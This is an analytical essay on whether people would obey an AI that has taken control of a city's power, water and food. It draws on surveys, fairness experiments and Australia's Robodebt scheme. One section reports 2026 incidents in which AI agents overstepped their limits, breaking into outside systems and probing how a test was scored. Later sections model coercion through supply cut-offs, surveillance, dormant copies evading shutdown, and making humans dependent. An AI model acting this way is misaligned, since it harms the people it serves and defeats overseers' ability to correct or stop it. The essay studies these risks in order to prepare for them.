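### What people mean when they say they trust AI

Surveys seem to suggest that many people would welcome government by AI. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, runs a survey called Global Dialogues, with about 1,000 people from around 70 countries in each round. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that over three rounds in 2025, the public "consistently" said AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives.

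The numbers are less striking, and they depend on who reports them. The Project Liberty newsletter (2025) compares trust in chatbots with trust in elected officials, while the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* presents the result as a claim about whether people trust chatbots or officials more.

| Finding as reported | Share of people | Where |
|---|---|---|
| AI would make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives | 38% | Collective Intelligence Project |
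| Trust their chatbot to act in their best interest | 50% | Collective Intelligence Project |
| Trust their chatbot to act in their best interests | 58%, against 28% for elected officials | Project Liberty |
| Trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives | 58% | Collective Intelligence Project |

The last two rows contain different claims. If 58 per cent trust their chatbot and 28 per cent trust officials, the share who trust their chatbot but not officials could be anywhere from 30 to 58 per cent, depending on how many people trust both. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* describes the gap as "thirty percent more people", but it is 30 percentage points, and 58 is more than twice 28.

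The first row, the most relevant to being governed, describes a minority of respondents. It also compares AI with governments that many respondents may despise, and the Taliban benefited from a similar comparison. The samples are too small to show much about any one country, since 1,000 people from 70 countries is an average of about 14 per country. Respondents also answer through an interface that uses AI, which may put off people who distrust the technology.

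People respond less favourably to other questions. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* describes a survey in Britain and Japan in which people were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but deeply resistant to handing decisions over to it. In 2021, IE University in Madrid asked people in 11 countries about giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm. Just over half of the European respondents were in favour, but 69 per cent of the British respondents were against it.

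Trusting a chatbot is also very different from being governed by one. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord can raise the rent. If she dislikes the answer, she can ignore it, rephrase the question or close the app. The chatbot can't fine her or turn off her water. It also doesn't have to rule for either her or the landlord and disappoint the other, as an official at a housing tribunal does. Chatbots may earn more trust partly because they seldom have to refuse people anything they need.

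The tenant's survey answer therefore isn't evidence of compliance, because the chatbot has given her no orders. It isn't evidence of legitimacy either, because nobody asked her whether an AI would have a right to give them. She may also not trust whoever runs the system. The Collective Intelligence Project found that people trust their AI companions more than almost any institution, but not the companies that build them.

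### When people see an algorithm's decision as fair

Experiments test acceptance more directly, because they present people with decisions, some of which go against them. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee had people read about decisions at work made by either a manager or an algorithm. Participants thought the algorithm was about as fair as the manager at assigning tasks and drawing up schedules. They thought it was less fair at hiring people and judging their performance, which they felt needed human judgement. By analogy, people might accept an AI that sets the hours for pumping water but object if it decides which families deserve more water.

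In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told online workers about an algorithm that would decide whether they got a valuable qualification. The workers rated it fairer when it decided in their favour, and this affected their ratings more than learning that it was strongly biased against some groups. Approval from people who win is therefore weak evidence that a system is legitimate, and the reaction of those who lose is much more informative, as it was with the Taliban's courts.

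The way an algorithm reaches a decision can also make that decision more acceptable. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, describes two experiments in which Americans rated the fairness of proceedings before human and AI judges. They rated the human judge as fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. The gap seemed to come more from doubts about whether an AI would consider the case thoroughly and get it right than from a belief that only a human can treat someone with dignity. If so, resistance to AI judges might fade as people come to see them as accurate.

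People still want a human to appeal to. In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) asked how people would want an algorithm's decision about them reviewed. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part, and a quick answer. Their reasons included dignity and being properly understood, but also a better chance of getting the result they wanted. An AI system that humans could no longer correct might offer hearings and explanations, but no person could overrule it on appeal.

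All four studies measured opinions about imagined or low-stakes decisions. None followed people who had lost money they needed for rent, or tested whether people who thought a decision was unfair would disobey it.

### A formula that charged people who had obeyed

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in welfare benefits. Hundreds of thousands of people lost money to it. The scheme used a simple formula rather than AI, but it shows the harm a state can do by applying a wrong rule automatically and on a large scale.

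Benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight. The tax office's records covered whole years, so the system divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly figures the person had reported. If the figures differed and the person couldn't explain why, which often required payslips from years before, the system could treat the average as the person's actual income and calculate a debt.

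Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman is out of work and receives benefits for 13 fortnights, then finds a job and earns $2,000 in each of the next 13. She reports everything correctly. The formula divides her $26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the system concludes that the government overpaid her by

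13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $5,850.

She owes nothing. If she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, averaging would not have harmed her. The errors affected people whose income varied, which is common among people who move on and off benefits.

The formula always produced the same debt from the same figures. But the woman could not have predicted the demand, because she had followed the rules as she knew them. Like the villagers whose militia punished people on rumour, she got little protection from obeying. So a machine can treat similar cases the same way without providing the kind of predictability Kilcullen has in mind.

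Many people paid anyway. The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly nine in ten. Some paid because they believed the letters or found it too hard to contest them. In other cases the government took the money out of benefits or tax refunds. The payments are evidence of compliance at most, not acceptance, and many of the people who made them were furious.

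Humans could have stopped the scheme at any time, but that power didn't help much because the people who held it didn't want to use it. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way would be unlawful without new legislation, and members of an appeals tribunal later ruled against it. The government didn't challenge those rulings in a higher court, and it didn't change the method until November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission on the scheme, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her 2023 report.

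### Do AI agents keep to their instructions?

Robodebt's formula worked as its designers specified. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves and choose their own steps, are less certain to do what their developers intend. In 2026, several went beyond what their developers had authorised.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents had joined the attack, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that had been set up wrongly. In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal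 report that OpenAI had shelved a new model because, in internal tests, it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

A system can also keep to its limits on one attempt and break them on the next, so people can't always predict what it will do from its instructions. In September the UK's AI Security Institute reported on simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with some of its safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in about three runs in ten.

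These cases are not a fair sample of how AI agents behave. Most came from tests of hacking ability, which give agents the tools and a reason to break into computer systems. Agents that stay within their limits also don't make the news. The forecasting models in a grid's control room are much simpler than these agents and can't decide to attack anyone.

The incidents also concern rules that developers set for agents, whereas Kilcullen's theory is about rules that a ruler sets for the public. An agent could ignore its developer's instructions and still give every household the same ration of electricity each day. But if an agent breaks rules that get in the way of its task, residents would have reason to doubt that it would keep an inconvenient promise to them. A direct test would give a system the same ration disputes many times, changing only irrelevant details such as names, and check whether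 its decisions matched the published rules.

Humans could still stop the systems in all of these cases, but they first had to notice what was happening. Some of the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July dated back to April.

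## Could an AI that runs utilities and supply win compliance by default?

This question is hypothetical, because no AI system runs a country's power, water and food supply beyond anyone's control. It supposes a loss of control in which people stay alive and supplied. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher includes both deliberate takeovers by an AI and gradual losses, in which people depend on AI for so long that they no longer know how to manage without it. Utilities and supply could keep running in either case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls one such outcome permanent human disempowerment. People might be numerous and prosperous,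 but they would have lost any real influence over civilisation's future and any realistic way of regaining it. The paper does not estimate how likely this is.

Suppose an AI has taken control of utilities and supply in a city of a million people. The shops have food and the taps run, but the engineers who used to manage the grid can't override the AI. It requires people to keep away from its data centres, accept the rations it sets, and turn up for repair work when called. Would they comply?

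### The argument for compliance

The case that they would has four steps:

1. People follow whoever provides for them most predictably, even if they dislike the provider.
2. An AI that ran the utilities and supply chains would be the most competent provider.
3. Resisters could not match what it supplied.
4. Most people would therefore comply, and resistance would have no base among them.

Kilcullen's theory only partly supports the claim that people follow predictable providers. He was writing mainly about rules, whereas an AI would mainly provide water and power, and the evidence that providing these wins compliance is weaker. He was also comparing armed human groups that compete for the same population. After a loss of control, the AI might have no competitors, so a theory about how people choose between rivals would explain little about whether they would comply.

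If no one else can supply what people need, the AI's competence may hardly matter. Russia gets compliance in occupied Ukraine even where heat, water and power often fail. An AI might likewise win compliance by default while running the city badly.

The AI also has to ask something of people before they can comply with it. If it supplied water but set no rules, it would have customers, but it would not govern them.

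### What a threat to cut off supplies adds

For the villager facing a militia, obeying was the safer choice when (q − p)H > b, where *q* and *p* were the chances of punishment for defying and for obeying, *H* the harm it did him, and *b* his gain from defiance. A ruler that also supplies him can threaten to stop. The condition then becomes

(q − p)H + c(S − A) > b.

Here *S* is the value to him of what the AI supplies, and *A* is the value of what resisters could supply instead, which is at most *S*. The variable *c* is his chance of losing his supply if he defies the AI minus his chance of losing it if he complies.

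The table works through some invented numbers. The gain from defiance, *b*, is 10 throughout.

| Situation | Left side of the condition | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Resisters can supply nothing | 5 + 0.3 × (40 − 0) = 17 | Obey |
| Resisters can supply 30 | 5 + 0.3 × (40 − 30) = 8 | Defy |
| The AI supplies everyone whatever they do (c = 0) | 5 + 0 × (40 − 0) = 5 | Defy |
| People expect the supply to end soon, so they value it at only 10 | 5 + 0.3 × (10 − 0) = 8 | Defy |
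| Resisters match the AI's supply, but the threat of punishment rises from 5 to 12 | 12 + 0.3 × (40 − 40) = 12 | Obey |

With these numbers, resisters need to supply a little over 23, or just under 60 per cent of what the AI provides, before people will defy it. But backup supplies protect people only from a cut-off. If the AI can also punish them harshly enough, they will obey even when they have enough supplies.

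A supply that arrives whatever people do doesn't compel them to obey. It can help the AI only by making them less inclined to defy it, perhaps because comfortable people see less to gain. If that lowered *b* from 10 to 4, they would obey, but the threat of punishment would still be what compelled them.

Cutting off a whole district may also compel people less than it seems. If the AI shuts off water to 50,000 people whenever it detects sabotage anywhere among them, one more person's defiance barely changes the chance of a cut-off, so *c* is close to zero for each of them. The residents might police one another, but they would first have to agree on who is to blame.

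Nobody has measured these quantities for an AI ruler, and the condition describes one person's calculation, leaving out conviction, habit and what the neighbours are doing. It is mainly useful for showing which facts would matter.

### Surveillance without informers

An AI that ran the phones, payments, electricity meters and cameras would already have much of the information that human rulers have to get from informers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) expects AI to make surveillance more extensive and more accurate, and suggests that a state with such tools might predict unrest and stop it before it puts any pressure on the government.

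Better detection would allow milder punishments. Suppose someone would gain 10 by defying a ruler, leaving supplies aside. If the ruler catches 30 per cent of offenders and wrongly punishes 2 per cent of the innocent, the punishment must inflict harm of about 36 to deter him. If the ruler catches 90 per cent with the same rate of mistakes, harm of about 11 is enough, so a fine might deter people whom a militia would have had to beat.

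Cut-offs could be just as selective. A besieging army has to starve a whole town, but a company with smart meters can already disconnect a single home remotely. An AI that controlled the meters could raise *c* for the people who defied it without cutting off their neighbours.

Many armed groups can't afford to be this selective. An AI could, though with no rival it might have little reason to bother.

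An AI that didn't need informers would have little need for public support. Soldiers could have died because the Afghan farmer kept quiet about the bomb in the road. The government wouldn't have needed his help if a camera had filmed the men burying the bomb.

These predictions may overstate what surveillance can do. Sensors break down, and accurate records don't guarantee accurate accusations. Robodebt had official income data and still demanded money from people who had followed the rules. Kulveit and colleagues are also describing governments that use AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) does the same, and warns that a state with a monopoly on the most powerful AI might build an unshakable totalitarian regime. An AI that ruled alone would start without a police force, so it would need robots, or people it could pay or threaten, to act on what its cameras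 recorded.

### The cost of switching it off

The AI might be safe from its subjects even if it threatened nobody. If anyone managed to switch it off, everyone in the city, including people who had never defied it, would lose S − A until somebody restored the service. An unconditional supply therefore matters a great deal to a group deciding whether to shut the system down, even though it doesn't affect one person's decision about whether to obey an order.

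Kulveit and colleagues describe how a society could reach that point slowly, without any AI plotting it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human work, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for labour has been around 60 per cent of it for over a century. If AI does the work instead, people lose both their income and their bargaining power.

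A government could tax the AI systems' profits and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would shift the problem to the government, which would no longer need tax from the people who relied on its payments. Like the city's residents, those people would be living on a supply that someone else could make conditional. Kulveit and colleagues believe the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible.

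Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the same drift to competition. Firms that let AI make decisions move faster than firms that don't, so the slower ones have to copy them. Managing the faster economy then takes still more AI. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Each decision looks sensible at the time, but shutting the AI off becomes more and more harmful, until doing so would cut off people's livelihoods.

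Both accounts give good reasons to expect that switching off will become harder, but they don't establish that it will become impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that an organisation might keep the legal authority and physical access to shut down a system but have no workable substitute for it. But they are stricter about claims of irreversibility, which they insist must explain why every realistic way to recover would stay unavailable. Showing that people had failed to recover by some date would not be enough. They add that independent backup systems, people who still have the old skills, and rehearsed handovers can make stopping easier.

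A society's dependence on an AI system can be judged by how long it could manage without the system and whether anyone could rebuild it in that time. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI infrastructure to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. But grids do fail, and engineers can restart them because they have trained for it. An economy would be closer to irreversible dependence if nobody had run the grid without AI for thirty years.

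A shutdown might also have to last a long time. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI could leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices and start again once people reconnected them. He therefore distinguishes containing an AI from eliminating the threat, and wants the threat eliminated before anyone lifts containment. The population would need substitutes for as long as the search for copies took, which nobody could predict.

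### Would people know its rules?

Keeping the pumps running and governing predictably are separate skills. An AI could be excellent at the first and poor at the second.

Suppose the AI shares out electricity by a formula with thousands of inputs. A family gets twelve units on Monday and seven on Tuesday. The formula might treat every household the same way and waste less power than any human planner could, but the family would not know how to keep the fridge on. Kulveit and colleagues worry that law in general could become like this. If AI systems draft and interpret the rules, people may be unable to follow them without help from AI, and in the city that help might come only from the system that made the rules.

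The AI might also change its rules quickly. Kulveit and colleagues note that an AI administration could introduce new regulations almost instantly, which would make it efficient but could leave people unsure which rules currently applied. Hadfield and Weingast argue that neighbours can enforce rules together only if the rules are public, clear and stable. If the city's residents couldn't tell what the rules were, the AI would have to do all the enforcing itself.

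Unreadable rules would not always matter. Hardly anyone in Texas understands the program that decides how much each power station produces, and people don't need to understand it to turn on a light. They do need to understand what they must do or avoid, and an AI could publish ten short rules about that without explaining its engineering. But it might not follow them, since some AI agents in 2026 went beyond what their developers had authorised.

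People might also reject the AI's right to rule them, however clear its rules were. That would probably raise *b*, because someone who thinks the ruler is a usurper gains more self-respect by defying it. But people in occupied Ukraine took Russian passports, which suggests that people might comply anyway. Beliefs about a ruler's right to rule matter most when nobody is checking whether people obey, and the AI might nearly always be checking.

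### Why would it keep supplying people?

The argument for compliance assumes that the supply will continue. Olson's stationary bandit protects farmers because he lives on what they grow. An AI's reason for keeping people supplied would depend on what it needed from them.

An AI that needed people would be in much the same position as the bandit. Gruetzemacher says an advanced AI must have data centres, networks, robots, factories and power to operate. Unless robots can build and repair all of these, people have to. The AI would then have a reason to feed people and reward their work reliably, and they could hurt it by refusing to work. It would also have a reason to make the supply conditional, so *c* would be high.

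This might not last. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production might bring this below $1, though robots that matched people at every task would need much more technical progress. Even at that price, people living at bare subsistence could be cheaper for some jobs. The AI would then have an economic reason to keep those workers alive, but not to keep them comfortable or to feed anyone who couldn't work.

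An AI indifferent to people might keep supplying them because that was its original task and nothing had replaced it. It would not care whether they approved of it and would have no reason to cut them off unless they got in its way, but it might neglect them. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that becomes so devoted to AI activity that it stops maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people need to survive. For example, residents who obeyed every rule could still lose their water if a pump that served only households broke and fixing it contributed to none of the AI's goals.

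An AI that competed with people for the resources they live on would be worse. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even in a growing economy. People would then get less for obeying each year. As *S* shrank, the threat to withhold it would weaken, and *p* would rise because people who complied would suffer anyway. They would have good reason to resist but perhaps no means, and by then the AI might not need their compliance.

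Oil states are a partial comparison because their governments are funded mainly by oil and need little tax from citizens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty as a result. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have long spent oil money on cheap energy and public jobs for their citizens. So a ruler that doesn't need people's work may still provide for them. But these rulers are human and have to worry about revolts and their soldiers' loyalty. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. An AI with robot soldiers would not depend on the loyalty of human ones.

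The AI might still supply people because that was easier than fighting them, but this reason would last only as long as they could damage it. An AI might also have learned in training to value people's welfare, and it could then keep serving them without needing anything in return. Nobody can yet verify that a system has such a motive, so residents would have to guess its reasons from its behaviour. All these kinds of AI might behave alike while they still needed human repair crews.

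### How far could backup supplies go?

Resisters would have to raise *A*, the value of what people could get without the AI. Research on how societies might cope with infrastructure collapse gives some idea of what is possible. Much of it comes from ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which exists to promote preparation for such collapses.

The harm from a blackout depends heavily on how long it lasts. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that links five kinds of critical infrastructure, with Venezuela's 2019 blackouts as a case study. Its results suggest that a cyberattack on the American grid would seriously disrupt the food supply, but that fair distribution might prevent famine. If a high-altitude nuclear explosion damaged the grid with an electromagnetic pulse and recovery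 took a year, famine could become widespread.

Distributing stored grain fairly is a job for a government, because someone has to decide who gets it and people have to believe that their rations will reach them. If resisters could run a rationing scheme that people trusted, they would provide much of the predictable order that Kilcullen describes, and the same stocks would last longer.

Growing food is harder. A hectare of potatoes that yields 20 tonnes provides roughly 15 million kilocalories, enough to feed about 18 people for a year. Each person would need about 550 square metres, a plot of about 23 metres by 23, which is more than most city households have. A city of a million would need about 550 square kilometres. The crop would take months to grow, so people would need a stockpile until the first harvest.

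Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, made a more careful study of a median-sized city in a temperate climate. They measured house plots and open spaces on satellite images and worked out which crops would give the most energy and protein per hectare. Even if the city switched radically to growing food within its limits, they treat large-scale farming on nearby land as a necessary supplement. Such farming normally runs on liquid fuel, which the AI might control.

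Simpler technology could replace some of the fuel. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* recommends research into how quickly societies could produce hand tools, animal-drawn tools and equipment that turns wood into gas for engines. It also mentions seaweed, protein that communities could extract from leaves, and backup communications. These are proposals for study and can't yet be relied on. The paper's estimates of crop losses assume that people can make and distribute the tools, so losses would be worse if they couldn't.

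The most productive substitutes are industrial. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) identifies growing edible bacteria on natural gas as one of the most scalable ways for the United States to make food without farming. This requires gas pipelines and factories, which a government could prepare before losing control but a resistance group could hardly run in secret afterwards.

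Small local sources could also meet basic needs for water and power. Aid agencies plan for about 15 litres of water per person a day in an emergency, much less than people in rich countries normally use. For a neighbourhood of 10,000 people that is 150 cubic metres a day, which several good wells with hand pumps could supply. Solar panels could run radios, lamps and a fridge for insulin, but they could not easily run a city's sewage works or a steel mill.

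The value of a partial supply therefore depends on what is being supplied. Fifteen litres of clean water may be a tenth of what a household used to get, but it provides most of the value because it keeps people alive. Half the calories someone needs, however, will only delay starvation. So resisters could probably replace much of the value of the AI's water and a small but important part of its electricity. They could probably replace only a fraction of its food unless they had farmland and stockpiles.

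Imports could fill some of the gap. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, found that the world's food trade copes well with minor disruptions but is vulnerable to major ones. A single region that broke away from the AI might survive on imports, as long as the AI didn't also run the ports or the exporting countries. If every region broke away at once, there might be nobody to import from.

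These studies also leave out an active opponent. They mostly plan for storms, wars and single attacks, after which people can repair things in peace. An AI trying to keep people dependent could find the potato fields from the air and burn them, or buy up the seed. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards that look separate can fail together because they rely on the same infrastructure. People with backup generators would still depend on the AI if they had to order diesel through it.

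Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to build the reserves in advance, giving priority to food, medicines and spare power capacity. His most drastic measures include shutting down power and production, and he argues that officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know the population can survive it. He also thinks visible reserves might deter a hostile AI by making a takeover less certain to work. The deterrent effect is speculative, because it depends on how such an AI would weigh risks. The case for stockpiles doesn't rely on it, since they would be just as useful in an ordinary blackout.

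### Courts, self-rule and a promise about the future

Resisters could provide some services without farmland, such as courts. A court needs a room, a few trusted people and a way to enforce its verdicts, and Irish republicans held theirs in barns and creameries. Even people who relied on the AI for water might prefer a human judge for an inheritance dispute, particularly if they couldn't understand the AI's decisions. Human courts would count towards *A*, because order is part of what a ruler supplies.

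The courts would be weak wherever the AI cared about the result. They could settle disputes between neighbours who had to keep dealing with one another, since a boycott would hurt whoever ignored the verdict, but they couldn't make the AI restore someone's electricity. An AI indifferent to people might leave such courts alone, and they could then run for years without weakening its control over anything else.

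Self-rule is a different kind of offer because it makes defiance more attractive without changing the supply. With the numbers in the table, resisters who could supply nothing would have to raise *b* from 10 to more than 17. Appeals to freedom and dignity had a similar effect during the first intifada, though many labourers still crossed into Israel to work.

A human government's most promising offer may be assurance about the future. If people believe the AI will feed them only until its robots can do the repairs, they will value its supply much less, and the table shows that this alone could change their minds. The government could point out that it would always need its citizens' work, taxes and soldiers, an argument that should appeal even to people who think the AI's service is excellent now.

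But people would have to believe the resisters, who might seem less reliable than the AI. A committee that can't say where next month's food will come from would struggle to persuade people with warnings about the next decade. Each day that the taps ran would also improve the AI's record, although a good record is weak evidence that the service will continue if it depends on a need that is about to disappear. Some residents, such as a family that the AI had moved into a better flat, would also have a vested interest in it.

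### What kind of base would resisters need?

Even if most people complied, resistance could still have popular support, as it did in the first intifada, which followed twenty years of outward quiet. Resisters need only a minority to actively help them, as long as the rest don't report them.

That kind of silence would protect them much less from an AI that could find them without informers. Strikes might fail too. Forethought warns that civil disobedience could lose its force if AI systems can replace the people who refuse to work. It is concerned with human coup leaders who use AI, but the reasoning applies equally to an AI that rules by itself. Freeing Mosul also took an outside army, and no such army would exist if the AI ran every country.

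The argument for compliance by default is therefore most convincing for a late stage, when machines do the repairs, the AI can single out individuals and nobody has kept a working alternative. Earlier on, a few hundred engineers who can still restart a grid by hand would make a shutdown survivable, and they would be more useful to a resistance than a much larger crowd of sympathisers. They would also have to train successors, which is hard if the AI never lets them touch the grid.
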